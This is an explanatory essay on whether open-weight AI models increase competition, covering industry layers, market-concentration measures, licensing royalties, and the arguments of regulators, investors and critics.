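# Do open-weight AI models increase competition in the AI industry?

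## Open-weight models and the layers of the AI industry

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a file of numbers called weights. Many of the best-known developers (the companies and laboratories that train models) keep this file on servers they control and sell access to the model. A model available only as a service is called closed. Other developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the file so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Competition authorities, legislators and AI companies disagree about whether open-weight models make the industry more competitive.

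For years, AI developers normally published their models' weights. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from the software analyst firm RedMonk, dates the practice to at least 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet was released with its weights. In 2019, OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 for nine months, and it kept the successor, GPT-3, closed. It published weights again in 2025, for gpt-oss. Meta moved from the open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, though it later promised to release Muse Spark's weights. Because companies change their policies, it is safer to apply the label "open" to individual releases than to whole companies. Of the 96 models that RedMonk was tracking in 2026, 51% were open in some way.

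### What open weights allow

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers stored in a file that determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Training on many examples sets their values. Customers of a closed model send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and receive answers, but they never get the weights themselves.

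People who have a model's weights can also customise it, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language that the original data covered poorly. They can also shrink it by storing its weights less precisely, or merge it with other models. All of this takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow. Some closed developers offer fine-tuning too, through their APIs and on their own terms.

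A developer also cannot take back weights it has published, because people who have downloaded them can pass them on. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. If a business builds on such a model, the developer cannot later switch it off or withdraw it. The business can also run the model on its own or rented machines without showing its data to the developer, which NTIA singled out as important in health care and finance.

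Users may be allowed to run an open-weight model but lack the hardware to do so. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. RedMonk judges it very unlikely that anyone will run the model locally. IBM's Granite models, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer, are meant to run on a company's own premises. Most users of the largest open-weight models will therefore pay someone else to run them, as users of closed models do, but open weights allow a wider range of companies to provide that service.

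Open source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024 to try to settle the meaning of a term many developers were using loosely. It requires developers to release the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. The initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* acknowledges that weights alone free an adopter from a particular vendor, but argues that they do not give the access needed to study and modify a system properly. Few developers release more than weights. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Firefox maker Mozilla, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included the training-data recipe. Fuller releases exist, such as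 a national model from a public consortium in Switzerland, which published the weights, data and training code.

A rival that has a model's weights without the training recipe can sell the model, adapt it and build products on it, but cannot retrace how the developer made it. To offer a next-generation model, the rival must either train one by its own methods or wait for the developer to publish again.

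### From chips to customers

Whether open weights spread market power depends heavily on the layer of the industry. The account of the middle layers here follows *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), in which economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft studied the sale of model access to businesses.

Chips are the first layer of the AI industry. Companies such as Nvidia design the processors that train and run AI models, and an open-weight model needs them as much as a closed model of the same size and design. The three major cloud companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, install chips in data centres and rent them out, as do smaller ones. The industry calls chips and data centres together "compute".

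Developers use compute to train models. Demirer and colleagues say that data, computing resources and expertise limit how many firms can compete in closed models at the frontier. Some developers modify another developer's open weights, which is a much cheaper way to enter the market.

A finished model earns money only when someone runs it to answer requests, which is called inference. A host is a company that does this for paying customers, whether or not it trained the model. A host needs compute, software to manage the work, and the model's weights. Hosting a closed model requires its developer's agreement, but a company with good engineers and enough chips can download an open-weight model, subject to its licence, and start hosting it. DeepInfra, Fireworks, Together AI, Groq and Cerebras all host open-weight models, most of them exclusively, and they compete on speed and reliability as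 well as price.

Applications and distribution come last. Applications are the products people use, such as ChatGPT or the programming tool Cursor. Distribution is how those products reach people, for example through an office suite, a phone or a cloud company's existing contracts. This part of the industry also includes gateways, which pass customers' requests to many different models through a single connection and can therefore measure which models customers use. OpenRouter, the leading gateway, charges 5.5% on the credits its customers buy and can send each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest at that moment. This lowers switching costs, the money and work of changing supplier. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, according to Mozilla.

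A firm can operate in several of these layers. Google trains models, runs a cloud and sells inference. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Anthropic has named AWS its primary training partner. Counting developers alone would not reveal these ties.

Businesses can buy access to Claude, a closed model, directly from Anthropic or through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, which Anthropic has authorised to sell it. Demirer and colleagues observe that a developer selling through several clouds gains reach while still controlling the terms of access and the price. A customer who finds Claude too expensive from one seller therefore has little to gain from trying the others. The real alternative is to switch to another model, which involves a lot of testing and rewriting.

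By late 2025, some open-weight models each had more than twenty hosts. No single host can keep the price of such a model high, because customers can get the same model elsewhere, often by changing a setting in a gateway. Hosts differ in speed, outages and how much text they let a model take in at once, but their offers are similar enough that Demirer and colleagues describe steady downward pressure on prices, with some hosts giving away access to popular models. This competition reduces the margin on running a model, but it doesn't compensate the developer for training the model or change the price of the chips it runs on.

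### Entry, prices and market power

The claim that open-weight models "increase competition" can mean that more firms enter the industry, that customers pay less, or that market power is more widely spread. Market power is a firm's ability to charge well above cost, or to impose poor terms, without losing much business. People in this debate often mistake evidence about one of these outcomes for evidence about all three.

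Thirty new companies might start hosting the same open-weight models in a year and compete with one another for customers. But if customers of a leading closed model do not see those open-weight models as a substitute, the new hosts give the closed model's developer no reason to cut its price, and the developer's customers do not benefit.

Prices can fall even when no new firms enter the market. Chips improve, engineers get more answers out of each one, and two established rivals may pass the savings on because they are competing with each other. A rich firm may also use profits from another business to sell below cost for a while, and end up with fewer rivals than before. Price trends also depend on which price is measured. The price of a fixed level of ability can drop steeply while the average price customers pay per token (the unit of text, roughly a short word, used to measure and bill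 model use) hardly changes, because customers keep trading up to better models. Demirer and colleagues found this combination.

Market power can become less concentrated among model developers without customers saving anything. Suppose three developers of equal size replace one dominant developer, but all three must buy from the same chip company. The chip company can raise its price and collect what the dominant developer used to earn. Market power has then moved from the developer layer to the chip layer, which is close to what critics of the optimistic view expect.

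### Measuring concentration

Nobody can observe market power directly, so the usual proxy is concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Measuring concentration requires market shares, which in this industry can be shares of tokens processed (token share) or of money spent (spending share). The two differ when prices differ, and the gap is wide between open-weight and closed models. Mozilla estimated that open models had roughly a third of usage but 4% of revenue.

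Here is an invented market with three firms. A and B sell closed models, and C sells an open-weight one.

| Firm | Tokens sold (millions) | Price per million | Revenue | Token share | Spending share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | $8 | $240 | 30% | 60% |
| B | 30 | $4 | $120 | 30% | 30% |
| C | 40 | $1 | $40 | 40% | 10% |

C is the largest firm by tokens and the smallest by money. The standard way to turn such shares into one number is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

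HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The market above has an HHI of 30² + 30² + 40² = 3,400 by tokens and 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600 by spending. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises both when there are fewer firms and when they are less equal in size. It ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is about 2.9 by tokens and 2.2 by spending.

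Suppose C now leaves the selling of access to twenty hosts, which split its traffic equally and charge the same price. If shares are counted by host, each newcomer has 2% of the tokens, and the token HHI drops from 3,400 to 900 + 900 + (20 × 2²) = 1,880. But each has only 0.5% of the spending, so the spending HHI drops from 4,600 to 3,600 + 900 + (20 × 0.5²) = 4,505, and A still receives 60% of the spending. If shares are counted by developer instead, both HHIs stay the same, because C trained the model regardless of who runs it. An HHI for the AI industry therefore means little unless one knows which layer it describes and whether it counts tokens or money.

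The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) says the American competition agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. A market of five equal firms would be above the 1,800 threshold, and one of six would be below it. The thresholds come from the Merger Guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in December 2023. A change of administration in 2025 raised doubts about whether the guidelines would last. That February, Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the FTC, told its staff that the commission would use them until it adopted any revisions. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, also sent his staff a memo on continuing to use them. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers last updated in July 2026,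 describes the guidelines as still shaping the agencies' reviews.

The agencies wrote the threshold for judging mergers, and they presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is likely to increase market power. If B bought C in the original example, the spending HHI would rise by 2 × 30 × 10 = 600. A high HHI without a merger is not illegal and does not prove market power. Two firms may both price near cost at an HHI of 5,000 if their products are identical and customers can switch overnight. A firm with only a fifth of the market may still exploit customers who have no way to leave.

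Mozilla, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, start-up associations and FTC staff argue that free access to capable models lets more firms build, compete and leave a supplier they dislike. NTIA similarly wrote that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". Critics such as the researcher David Gray Widder and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, respond that a few firms control chips, cloud computing and access to customers no matter who publishes weights, and that large firms release models when doing so serves their own interests.

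## The case that open weights increase competition

In early 2023 Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, warned in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting defence against freely available models. The memo leaked that May under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Meta had shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers, someone had leaked them to the public, and within weeks hobbyists were adapting the model for a few hundred dollars. Sernau predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model once free ones of similar quality existed. Free models have since come close to closed ones in quality, but customers still spend far more on closed models. In a September 2026 capability ranking that Mozilla reproduced, closed models held the top four places and open-weight models the next four.

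Most people who make the case today use an argument that can work even if the best model is always closed, as long as open-weight models are good enough for many jobs. They say that new firms can enter without training a model, that companies that host the same weights have to compete with each other, and that customers can leave a supplier who treats them badly.

### Entry without a training bill

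Training a large model is expensive, but each further copy costs very little. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report, compares models with books and television shows in this respect, and puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million. Suppose a start-up wants to sell contract-checking software to 2,000 law firms. If it trained its own model at that cost, it would need $50,000 from each firm to recover the training cost. If it instead spent $200,000 adapting an open-weight model, it would need $100 from each firm to recover that cost.

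The start-up could also avoid the cost of training by renting a closed model through an API. Open weights, however, make it independent of the model's developer, who may sell a competing product. NTIA noted that established firms may cut off API access for start-ups that threaten them.

In a July 2024 blog post, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology drew on the history of open-source software to suggest that open weights could create value, "including enabling greater innovation, driving competition, improving consumer choice, and reducing costs". Three weeks later, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, endorsed the post at an FTC meeting. In *Comments of Andy Jung*, Jung (2024) presented these effects as already occurring, whereas the staff had written only that they could occur.

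In a speech at Y Combinator that same July, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, described how open-weight models could help start-ups. She said in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024) that developers who skip "expensive model training" can put their capital into products, and that venture capital can fund new applications instead of another model. As a precedent, she cited Linux, the free operating system that now runs the New York Stock Exchange, among other things. But she also said that the biggest technology companies had a head start in talent, computing and data, and she called openness "just one way" to make competition fairer. The other ways she listed included challenging mergers, banning non-compete clauses and investigating partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

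Her hosts had a financial interest in the argument. Y Combinator takes a stake in the start-ups it trains, so anything that lowers their costs raises the value of its holdings. The same is true of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which coined the phrase "Little Tech" for start-ups, in contrast to Big Tech. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued that dominant companies use regulation to lock newcomers out. They did not mention open models there, but the firm told NTIA that open models increase competition because they do not restrict the use of AI to "gatekeeper companies". Its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, titled an opinion piece *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*.

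Big Tech is divided, however. In November 2024, a16z's two founders and Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Brad Smith wrote in *AI for Startups* that open-source models increase choice and make it easier for start-ups to build fine-tuned systems. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a submission to the US government, a16z describes itself as a leading investor in start-ups and in open-source AI developers. It therefore profits from open weights through its stakes both in companies that use free models and in companies that release them.

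These points don't refute the argument that open weights help start-ups enter the market. Engine, a lobby group for start-ups, told NTIA that openness relieves them of some of the most expensive work, so they can spend their limited resources on what sets them apart. That is hard to dispute, but it applies to firms that build on models. A start-up that adapts someone else's weights to check contracts, for example, enters the market for contract-checking software but doesn't add to the number of firms able to train a leading model.

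### Many sellers of the same weights

Suppose a company hosting an open-weight model spends $0.60 on compute and staff for every million tokens it processes. If it charges $1, another host can offer the same model at $0.90 and take its customers. Hosts can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $0.60 plus an ordinary return on the money invested. A closed model may cost just as little to run, but its developer can charge $5 if customers think it is worth that much, because nobody else can sell it without the developer's consent.

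This mechanism depends on the licence. Khan warned that a developer could publish weights on terms that prevent others from using them to compete seriously. Licences can also limit how far prices fall. After releasing its Llama 2 model in 2023, Meta said it wanted a share of the revenue when the largest cloud companies resold it. A cloud company that owes such a share cannot profitably charge only the cost of compute.

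Hosts also need somewhere to run the model. If they all rent from the same few cloud companies, competition between hosts pushes prices down only to what those companies charge. Hugging Face partly addressed this problem when it told NTIA that engineers have adapted open-weight models to run on single graphics chips and even on ordinary processors, which it said reduces "points of market concentration with cloud providers". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made a similar point about Mistral 7B, a model small enough for a laptop. A customer who can run a model on a laptop does not need a host, but this applies only to small models.

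Hugging Face (2024) described itself to NTIA as "an open platform for AI systems". Developers publish their weights there, and the company sells hosting and related business services, so it gains from every popular open release.

### The power to leave

An open-weight model can benefit customers who never use it, because it limits what closed developers can charge. For example, a company might pay a closed developer $70,000 a month. A host would run an open-weight substitute for $40,000 a month, but the substitute makes more mistakes, so the company would spend another $25,000 a month checking its work. Testing the new model and rewriting software for it would cost $120,000, or $10,000 a month spread over a year. Switching would therefore cost $75,000 a month, and the closed developer would lose the customer if it charged more than that. Without a substitute, the developer could charge nearly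 $150,000 a month if the service were worth that much to the company.

The open-weight model holds the price at $75,000 even though it has no share of this customer's usage or spending. Market shares can therefore understate its effect on price. They can also overstate it, because a worse substitute limits the price less. If the extra mistakes cost $80,000 a month instead of $25,000, the closed developer could charge up to $130,000.

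A second closed model would also limit the price, but its developer could later raise its own price or withdraw the product, which no single company can do to weights that many hosts already have. Khan said open-weight models could free start-ups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", giving the example of a sudden rise in the cost of API access. Open weights also protect start-ups when a developer changes its rules of use or retires a model.

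Mozilla emphasized this mechanism most. It told NTIA that reliance on one company's API or cloud platform can lock in public bodies as well as businesses, and that open alternatives reduce switching costs. NTIA went further, writing that companies building on open models can change cloud providers and other vendors "with ease". That fairly describes moving the same weights from one host to another, but not switching to a different model.

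Mozilla's slogan is that users of open models are "owners, not renters". Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares the AI industry with the browser market, where he says the open community that built Firefox kept Microsoft from controlling how people reached the web. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had almost the whole market in the early 2000s, so the comparison supports the claim that open code can break a monopoly. But most people now use Chrome, which Google also builds on open-source code, so the browser market also shows that openness does not prevent a market from concentrating again around a firm with strong distribution. Mozilla makes open-source AI tools and would gain if more developers chose open models.

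Academics at Stanford and Princeton extended the argument beyond prices to control over how models are used and behave. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that the developer of a closed model makes these decisions alone, while open weights spread them among everyone who adapts the model. They were more cautious about market power. Bommasani and colleagues told NTIA that open models promote competition in some layers of the industry but are unlikely to make the markets for computing and specialised hardware less concentrated. These researchers do not sell models, though much academic work on AI depends on access to weights.

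In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, recalled how Apple's rules had constrained what Meta could build for phones, and he said developers wanted to avoid the same dependence on a closed AI supplier. His August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, is about power more broadly. He wrote that if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, and he described open source as a force against the kind of centralization that harms "both safety and the economy". He told Axios in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

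Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta makes its money from advertising, so releasing free weights costs it less revenue than it would cost OpenAI. Nolan suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) that Meta also hoped openness would set it apart from rivals and give it a political argument for government support. The 2026 essay includes requests for policy changes that would help Meta, such as fewer restrictions on training data. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but not about who should lead it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Lane said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it designed, even if those systems were fully open source.

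Khan had included a similar warning among her conditions. She described an "open-first, closed-later" strategy, in which a firm uses openness to attract developers and gain scale, then closes once they depend on it. Her example came from an FTC lawsuit against Meta, which had let outside developers connect their apps to Facebook and later cut off those that challenged it. Customers would keep the version they had downloaded, but the field moves fast, so an old model may be a good substitute for only a year or so. Khan's other cautions were about licence terms and misuse, such as voice cloning for fraud.

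### The work of deployment

Weights that are free to download still take work to run, and a company gains no bargaining power from a substitute it cannot get working. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those who used open models ran them in a live product or service, compared with 63% for closed models.

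Poor performance does not seem to be the main difficulty developers have with open models. In Mozilla's breakdown, 17% of developers named it, while more named infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and complex deployment (23%).

Supporters can reply that hosting companies do much of this work for a fee. Their customers get much the same convenience as with a closed model and can still move to another host.

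The survey gives some reason to doubt that paying a host solves the whole problem. Among professional developers using closed models, the share who had put them into production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. For open models it rose only from 53% to 57%, although large enterprises can easily afford a host. SlashData concluded that better tools, hosting and ways to manage upgrades are missing, and that individual companies cannot make up for this just by spending money. Part of the gap may arise because free models cost little to try, so their users probably include more people who were only experimenting. Still, half of the developers using open models had put them into production, which is enough for the three mechanisms to operate, though for fewer customers than download figures would suggest.

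### Support across parties and borders

Khan was a Democratic appointee, but the Trump administration made a similar argument. Its *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, praised open-source and open-weight models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider. The plan let developers decide whether to release their weights and promised a supportive environment for those who did. That October, *WIRED* reported that the FTC had taken down the staff post on open weights. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reported that at least three AI-related posts from Khan's time had disappeared. Because the administration had praised open models three months earlier, the removal is poor evidence that it had turned against them.

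In France, the supplier that people want to avoid depending on is often American. Mistral, based in Paris, said in 2023 that releasing its models openly would help build a credible alternative to an emerging oligopoly in AI. President Emmanuel Macron has backed the company as part of a fight for national sovereignty. Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells models and services to governments and companies that want a European supplier. It is also not fully independent itself, because the data centre project that Macron praised in June 2025 relies on Nvidia chips. In its Action Plan, the US government hoped that American open models would become global standards, which is roughly what French officials would like to avoid.

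By the summer of 2026 Washington was debating restrictions on open-weight models. On 24 July Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from more than 200 companies and organisations that urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The signers used all three mechanisms. They argued that organisations could build on advanced models without training one or "paying frontier-model prices for every task", that competition would lower costs, and that customers would not be locked into a single provider. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which gives a new developer a cheaper way to catch up. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban and decided against it, although that does not show that the letter influenced the decision.

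Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Mistral and Meta signed the letter, as did the hosts Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. OpenAI and Google, which keep their most advanced models closed, also signed; Anthropic was not listed. The signers claimed that open weights create competition among chip and cloud companies as well as among developers, but they also asked the government to expand start-ups' access to compute, which open weights do not provide. The signers also included Nvidia and AMD, which sell the chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent them out. Cheap models increase demand for what these five companies sell, so their support is weak evidence that open weights threaten their market power.

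## The case that open weights leave concentration in place

Critics are not surprised that chip makers and cloud companies signed the July letter, because they get paid no matter who publishes the weights. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) made this argument in detail in *Open (For Business)*, and *Nature* published a later version in 2024 as *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. Meredith Whittaker is from the Signal Foundation and Sarah Myers West is from the AI Now Institute.

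Some who argue that open weights leave concentration in place agree that a well-documented open model lets outsiders examine it, reuse it and build on it. They consider this openness necessary for a level playing field, but not sufficient. They argue that only a few large companies can build large AI systems and run them at scale, and that publishing weights does not increase that number.

### What a rival still needs

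A company that downloads a model doesn't have to pay to train it but still has to pay to run it, which for a popular product can cost more than training did. Widder and colleagues cite a financial analysis firm's estimate that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to put ChatGPT into Bing. Most organisations cannot afford to train a new model. NTIA noted that Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on graphics chips in 2024, while planners of a US programme to give researchers AI computing had requested $2.6 billion over six years.

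Hardware has since become less of an obstacle for small users. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A law firm could buy the two machines and run the model for its own staff without paying a cloud company. A start-up could not serve a million users this way, so the argument still holds for companies that want to compete at scale.

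Data is a problem mainly for companies that want to train their own model. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, but turning it into good training data takes a lot of work. BLOOM's developers combined 498 datasets to train the open model, released in 2022, and filtered out spam and other noise partly by hand. A start-up that only fine-tunes someone else's model can skip most of this work.

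Developer tools are free, but large companies shape them. Most AI researchers use PyTorch, a programming framework that Meta created and still helps to fund. Widder and colleagues argue that this makes it easy for Meta to absorb outsiders' work, because the models outsiders build fit its systems. Google designed its own framework, TensorFlow, to work well with the chips it rents out. In 2023 most developers trained their models with CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, which works only on Nvidia's chips. Dependence on Nvidia may be weakening, at least for inference, since Muse Spark Open came with optimisations for AMD, Apple and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's.

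Finally, a product has to reach customers. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told NTIA that the big cloud companies choose whether to host open models, and could favour their own by making others harder or more expensive to use. AI Now's 2025 report *Artificial Power* argued more broadly that the largest technology companies profit from AI whichever developers succeed, because they own the infrastructure and the routes to customers.

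### Giving away a complement

Large companies may also gain from giving models away if they sell a complement, which is a product that becomes worth more when the price of the model falls. Suppose a business would pay up to $100,000 a year for an AI service that needs both a model and cloud computing. If the developer charges $60,000 for the model, the cloud company can charge at most $40,000. If the model is free, the cloud company can charge up to $100,000, and at that price the customer saves nothing.

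This only works if cloud companies do not compete hard with each other. If another offers the same computing for $45,000, the free model saves the customer $55,000. How much customers gain from open weights therefore depends partly on competition among cloud companies, which open weights do not directly affect.

Microsoft was fairly frank about this motive. In July 2023 it began offering Meta's Llama 2, although it had invested heavily in OpenAI, which sold a competing model. A spokesperson said a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the "go-to cloud platform for AI work", according to a press report that NTIA quoted. In China, Alibaba similarly publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud.

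Meta did not rent out computing, so its motive was different. Its AI models complemented its advertising business, because better and cheaper AI makes Facebook and Instagram more engaging. Outsiders who improve an open model also do some of Meta's development work for free. But Meta now offers its closed models to other companies through an API, so free weights can draw customers away from it, which they did not do when Zuckerberg argued for openness in 2024.

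A free model is just as useful to a start-up if its developer released it out of self-interest, but that motive affects whether the start-up can expect another one.

### Who releases weights, and for how long

OpenAI and Meta have both closed their best models and later released the weights of others. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. It released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use, but kept its flagship models closed.

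Meta published Llama weights through 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, as a closed product. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the launch as a pivot away from open weights. In August Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, and on 15 October it released Muse Spark's weights, as it had promised. The released version, called Muse Spark Open, is Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

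So neither company stopped releasing open weights permanently. But a start-up that had built its product on Llama 4, released in April 2025, waited more than a year for Meta's next open-weight language model without knowing whether there would be one.

However, the start-up could have switched to another developer's open-weight model, which is the best reply to the critics on this point. When Widder and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta was the most prominent supplier of open weights. Many leading releases now come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France, none of which owns a major cloud platform or a social network. If one of them stops releasing open weights, customers can turn to the others.

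Critics can answer that Alibaba, Tencent and Amazon also release open-weight models and are among the world's largest technology companies. Alibaba's Qwen is especially popular, with more than 150,000 published adaptations on Hugging Face by August 2026. Some smaller developers also have ties to large ones. Alibaba, for example, invested heavily in Moonshot. Still, the claim that open weights come mostly from a few large American companies is out of date, and customers are much less exposed to one company's change of policy than they were in 2023.

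### Licences that limit rivals

Several well-known models come with the kind of restrictive licence that Khan warned about. Critics use "open-washing" to mean marketing a system as open when it offers little openness. Widder and colleagues cited Llama 2 as a contested case, because Meta called it open source and the Open Source Initiative disagreed.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires a company to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Very few companies are that big, so the clause lets Meta withhold the model from its largest rivals without affecting start-ups.

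Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, affects much smaller companies. The licence for its predecessor, K2, only required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026). Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue over twelve consecutive months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

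The licence doesn't set a price for the agreement. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (August 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3. The talks were at an early stage. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed revenue-sharing deals, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

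Royalties weaken price competition between hosts. The host in the earlier example spent $0.60 on every million tokens. If it owed the developer 30% of its revenue, it would have to charge about $0.86 to break even. Moonshot also sells access to K3 but owes no royalty, so it could undercut every host that pays one if their running costs were equal.

K3's prices look consistent with this but do not prove it. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Wallstreetcn found that hosts such as Together AI and Modal charged about the same, while DigitalOcean and a few others charged slightly less. It considered the similarity surprising because the hosts' costs differ, but found no evidence that Moonshot sets their prices.

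Other Chinese developers are moving in the same direction. TMTPost's *The Price of Free* (免费的代价), published in September 2026, describes how open licences are becoming a way to charge, and discusses Z.ai and MiniMax along with Moonshot. Muse Spark Open also has its own licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let many but not all developers use it for free. But anyone may host gpt-oss or Muse Glimmer without paying a royalty.

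### Paying for the next model

Licence fees help pay for training. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argued that the economics of training favour a few large developers. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a developer with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the cost, while one with 10 million needs $100. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either would attract more customers. A model can also do many jobs, such as translation and programming, so a large developer can spread the cost over several markets.

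Open weights let other firms avoid this cost, but some developer still has to pay it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the AI Action Plan, argued in July 2026 that free models undercut the funding of new ones. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model and expects to earn it back evenly over two years. If a free model of similar quality appears after six months and drives the price down to the cost of inference, the developer recovers only $125 million. Investors would then be reluctant to fund its next model. The industry would become more concentrated if the only developers left were those with another source of income, such as advertising or cloud computing, as might happen. NTIA mentioned a milder version of this risk, that reliance on open models could reduce incentives for expensive research.

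One reply is that Mozilla's 4% estimate suggests free models have not yet taken much revenue from closed developers. But it also suggests that developers of open-weight models earn little from them, which helps explain Moonshot's licence. Royalties could keep independent developers in business but lead hosts to charge more. A customer might reasonably accept higher prices now to avoid having fewer developers to choose from later.

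### When required openness backfires

Some supporters of openness want governments to require it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents a mathematical model in which such a requirement can leave society worse off, because the developer responds by raising its price.

Their economic model has two periods. In the first, a company that wants to build an application can use only one developer's AI model. The developer chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and how much to disclose about its model. More disclosure makes the model cheaper to adapt. In the second period, another developer enters with a competing model at the low fee, and the company decides whether to switch.

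Disclosure has a drawback for the first developer, because it also makes the competing model cheaper to adapt. For example, the company can reuse published tools and settings. On the other hand, the company has gained experience with the first developer's model, and in the basic version of the theory this experience is useless with any other. The company stays if

kQ ≥ η

where η is the first developer's openness, Q is the company's adaptation effort in the first period, and k is how strongly experience lowers later costs. In this model, use of the application rises in step with Q.

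If k is small, the developer discloses everything, charges the high fee and accepts that the company will leave. If k is somewhat larger, keeping the company becomes worthwhile, so the developer still charges the high fee but discloses less. If k is larger still, the developer charges the low fee and discloses more, because heavy use in the first period builds enough experience to make the company stay.

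Requiring full openness does harm only in this last situation. Under the requirement, the company would leave regardless of the developer's fee, so the developer has no reason to keep the fee low. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to values from their own illustrations, with k set to 0.26. Welfare is all firms' profits plus the benefit to users.

| | Developer chooses | Full openness required |
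|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness (maximum 1.5) | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| First-period adaptation effort | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Second-period adaptation effort | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

Openness rises slightly, but the fee rises fivefold, and the company does much less with the model in the first period. The gain in the second period is too small to make up for this.

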